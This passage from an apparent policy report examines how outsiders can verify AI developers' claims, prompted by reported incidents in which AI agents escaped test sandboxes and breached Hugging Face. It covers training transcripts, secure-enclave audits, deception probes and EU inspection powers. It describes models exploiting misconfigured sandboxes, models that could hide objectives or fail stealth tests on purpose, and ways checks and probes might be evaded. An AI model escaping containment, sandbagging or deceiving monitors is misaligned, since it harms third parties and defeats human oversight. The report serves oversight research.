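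The critics are right about the scope. The tracing exercise shows that METR saw most of what happened on the message board in one week of July, but it provides no evidence about the weeks OpenAI excluded. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

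### Changes at the two companies

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the sandbox before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor the run as it happens. Instructions should read "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording cannot be false, and it still applies if the model can reach the internet.

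Testing for an internet connection beforehand would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake, but it might not have helped OpenAI, whose sandboxes had no direct connection. Anthropic's partners must therefore also have the model try to escape before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. When Anthropic checked its own recent tests, it found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

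OpenAI shut down the internal model and related models, removed the supporting service from its research sandboxes, and began adding independent layers of network control. It is also extending automated monitoring of models' reasoning to its tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff received an alert in June and let the test continue, so the pause rule may matter more than the earlier warning.

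### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how the two developers have since changed their risk assessments (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). The Commission received the two companies' replies on 24 November.

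Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, which can end in fines. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December.

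The EU's AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, which OpenAI had never intended to release.

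## Ways to verify confidential claims about training and testing

When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts it received were complete. OpenAI, like other developers of the strongest models, keeps its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data secret, because rivals could copy the models and criminals could misuse them. Outsiders therefore need ways to check claims about material that stays secret. They could re-run parts of the training, or test the model inside hardware that its owner can't tamper with. A government can also give inspectors a legal right to see the secret material.

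### Training transcripts

To check a developer's claim that it trained a model only on a certain dataset, a verifier could repeat the whole training run and compare the results. But that would take as much computation as the original run, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a check that takes less computation. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

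A dishonest developer could invent a transcript that ends in the right weights, for instance by claiming that training started from weights almost identical to the final ones. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer puts each item of data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the file. It then combines the codes into a seed:

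s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of data, r is a number the developer picks, and ∘ means joining the codes end to end. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one character of one document, it gets a different seed and has to start again, so it can't tailor the data to steer training towards weights it already has.

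The verifier then looks for signs that the training happened. A model's error on a document drops just after it trains on that document, and the effect fades later. So the verifier samples data from each segment of the run and checks that the error on it falls at the next checkpoint. With a 1% sample, these tests take about 1.3% of the computation used in training. For stronger evidence, the verifier picks a few segments, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. The verifier has to allow some tolerance because small hardware variations prevent the two from ever matching exactly.

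Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with training split into 18 segments. The tests that needed little computation exposed a transcript stitched together from two training runs, and another with invented checkpoints. Undeclared data was harder to catch, because a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the problem. But they acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught. If one segment in 18 is bad and the other tests don't flag it, re-running three at random uses a sixth of the original computation and has only a one-in-six chance of finding it. A small addition can still matter, for instance if it plants a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

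In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check much smaller steps. Their program runs alongside training and records every update to the weights in a signed chain, with a fingerprint of the data and of the weights before and after. It also replays a random 1% of the updates to confirm that the declared data and code produced them. On a model with two billion parameters, the program made training take at most 19% longer. It also detected added data that the low-compute tests of Choi and colleagues missed.

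Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through the run, which makes it easier to find. If the program replays 1% of all updates, the chance that it misses all k updates affected by cheating is 0.99^k, which is about 5% for 300 bad updates but 90% for ten. The method also assumes that the developer, who runs the recording program on its own machines, cannot forge or alter it. Liu and Sharma designed the method for verifiers who have at least the finished weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret would still have to show them to someone.

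Neither method would have settled whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models were graded on their reasoning. The protocol of Choi and colleagues doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training, so nobody can hash the data in advance. Even a protocol that covered it would confirm only that the declared program ran. If that program passes the reasoning to the grader by mistake, a replay repeats the mistake and the results match. Someone still has to read the program or scan its records, as OpenAI did.

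Other researchers are trying to make training verifiable without the developer having to show its data and weights to the verifier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove mathematically that it computed each update correctly without revealing the inputs. Liu and Sharma consider these too slow, citing a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead proposes repeating blocks of the training inside secure hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still listed proofs of training as a research topic.

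### Tests inside secure hardware

An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, showed how a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other could use one to test a model:

1. The enclave starts up, and the hardware signs a hash of the software inside it with a key that nobody can extract. Both sides check the signature and confirm that this is the software they agreed on.
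2. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

As an invented example, suppose the signed result is that a model refused 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests.

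| Question | What the signature establishes |
|---|---|
| Which model took the test? | The one whose weights match the published hash |
| Do customers use the same model? | Nothing, unless the product also runs in an enclave that reports its hash |
| Which test was it? | The one whose code and questions match the published hashes |
| Did the model refuse 970 requests? | Only that the scoring program counted 970 refusals |
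| Was this the company's only attempt? | Nothing, unless the company has to log every attempt |
| Were the requests realistic and varied? | Nothing |
| Would the model refuse if it didn't suspect a test? | Nothing |

The signature helps guard against false reporting and mix-ups. The outside reviewers of Google's scheming safety case were unsure which version of Gemini 2.5 Pro the tests covered, and published hashes would have identified it. But an enclave could have signed every earthquake simulation that Chubu submitted, because they were all genuine. It could also have signed any of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how the scoring program treated cheating.

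Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive to run. Amazon's enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so the team ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU without an enclave. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave.) The team also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version, so a signed result for one is only a rough guide to the other.

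Newer hardware has removed most of the extra computation that enclaves require. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts it at under 5% on Nvidia's H100, a GPU for data centres. Users still have to trust the companies that make the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. An auditor could repeat the test on hardware from different makers, so that a false result would require several of them to fail. But each extra enclave is another place from which the model or the questions could leak.

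### Trials with real secrets

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a rehearsal by Anthropic, Britain's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. They used GPT-2 and a set of biology questions as public stand-ins, and the test took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave. According to Trask and colleagues, the test used only five rows of the biology dataset.

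The trial that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026 used real secrets from both sides. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied dangerous requests that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. Keeping the questions from Google also prevents their use in training its next models.

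Each side was supposed to approve the other's code before it ran, because a program inside the enclave could otherwise leak the secrets. But some of Google's code was proprietary, and rewriting it for inspection would have taken too much work. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm what it contains. In addition, Google's own service signs and verifies the statement about what ran.

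An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that runs the computers. In this trial that company was Google, which also owned the model, so AVERI still had to place a fair amount of trust in the company it was testing. Half of the paper's authors also work at Google, though the paper discloses these weaknesses clearly. The paper reports that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, not computing power.

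Scale is another limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reports that secure computing on GPUs did not yet work across several chips at once. It therefore suited small checks on a single chip but not the training of a leading model, which needs hundreds or thousands of chips. Trask and colleagues hope to extend their method to clusters.

### What behavioural tests cannot establish

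Even a perfectly authenticated test may be the wrong kind of evidence. In the position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (May 2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents. They argue that many now call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will stay under human control, and has only limited power to cause a catastrophe. Developers mostly respond with tests of the model's behaviour. But a model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without one.

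The strength of this argument depends on how well the model can hide its objective. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model then passes a test. If a model with a hidden objective would always pass, the probability stays at 10%. If it would pass only half the time, the probability falls to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The assessor therefore needs to know how good the model is at concealment. Google DeepMind tried to measure this with its stealth tests, but a model could fail those on purpose too.

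Seth and Sankarapu's account of the law is weaker than their account of testing. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also acknowledge that a company may be able to comply just by filing documents, even if no outsider can verify the underlying claim. The word "demands" in their title may therefore be too strong for some of these laws.

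They accept behavioural tests where the stakes are moderate and the property is behavioural, such as bias against a group or resistance to a specified kind of error. Suppose a bank claims that changing only a customer's name changes its chatbot's advice less than 1% of the time. A tester can try 300 random pairs of customers who differ only in name, and if the advice is the same within every pair, the 3/n rule supports the claim at 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the model's objectives. If the claim is wrong, the bank can compensate its customers and correct the chatbot, which would not be possible after a catastrophe. Requiring experts to examine the inner workings of every such model would also keep them from work where they are needed more.

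For the most serious claims, Seth and Sankarapu want verifiers to look inside the model. In their proposed pilot, a verifier works in an enclave and tries to reproduce three kinds of evidence from the developer. The first is a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether the model has recognised a dangerous request. The second is an experiment that disables parts of the model to see which ones its refusals depend on. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the evidence can't be reproduced.

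Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at those rates, if only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers will produce about 99 correct alarms at best and 10,000 false ones. The developer might also train the model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. They think the pilot could work now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet in full for the largest models. If it fails, they would prefer that governments ask developers to prove narrower claims.

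### Inspectors with legal powers

When access is voluntary, a developer can refuse it or end it at any time. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that European regulators had no hands-on access to the leading models. OpenAI had offered them a version of GPT-5.5, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos had not led to access.

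According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 92* of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model either when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. A company that obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

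The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model, and for any access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't learn their questions. It can appoint outside experts, and must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

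On paper, this is far more access than METR had at OpenAI, where the investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack. But the regulation's list of examples doesn't mention training data or records of past training runs. The list is open-ended, and the Commission can demand documents separately, though it would then depend on the company to supply the right ones. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises only for certain AI systems, meaning finished products, not for the models they are built on. Employees can make reports through a secure tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. At Hamaoka, the regulator learned which records to request only because of a whistleblower.

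The Commission may also be unable to examine a model before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said that the rules would not apply during testing unless the model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, inspectors could investigate an escape only after it had affected the market.

Staffing is another constraint. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The Office has barely begun to use its new powers. Bloomberg reported that by early December 2026 it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information.

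### Reading the code

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how countries could check that each other's developers were following an approved safety case. Verifiers could re-run parts of the training and use enclaves to authenticate the tests. If the safety case relied on monitoring the model in use, the developer could keep the weights in a few secure places, where verifiers could confirm that the monitors were running. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of this technology was not ready, and that governments wanting to verify a safety case soon would probably need much more direct access, "such as inspectors directly reviewing code".

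Later trials have not changed that much, because they covered single tests of small models, and safety cases also make claims about training. Inspectors can check some of those claims well by reading code. For example, an inspector who followed the model's output through the software to the grader could have found the error that exposed Claude's reasoning, without any new technology. But the inspector would need to know what to look for, and the developer would have to trust them with some of its most valuable secrets.

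The code an inspector reads can also differ from the code that ran, just as the Nimrod's design documents did not show the state of its insulation after 30 years. For a test small enough to run in an enclave, the inspector can hash the code they read and compare the result with the hash in the signed statement. For a full training run, they would have to compare the code with the developer's own logs.
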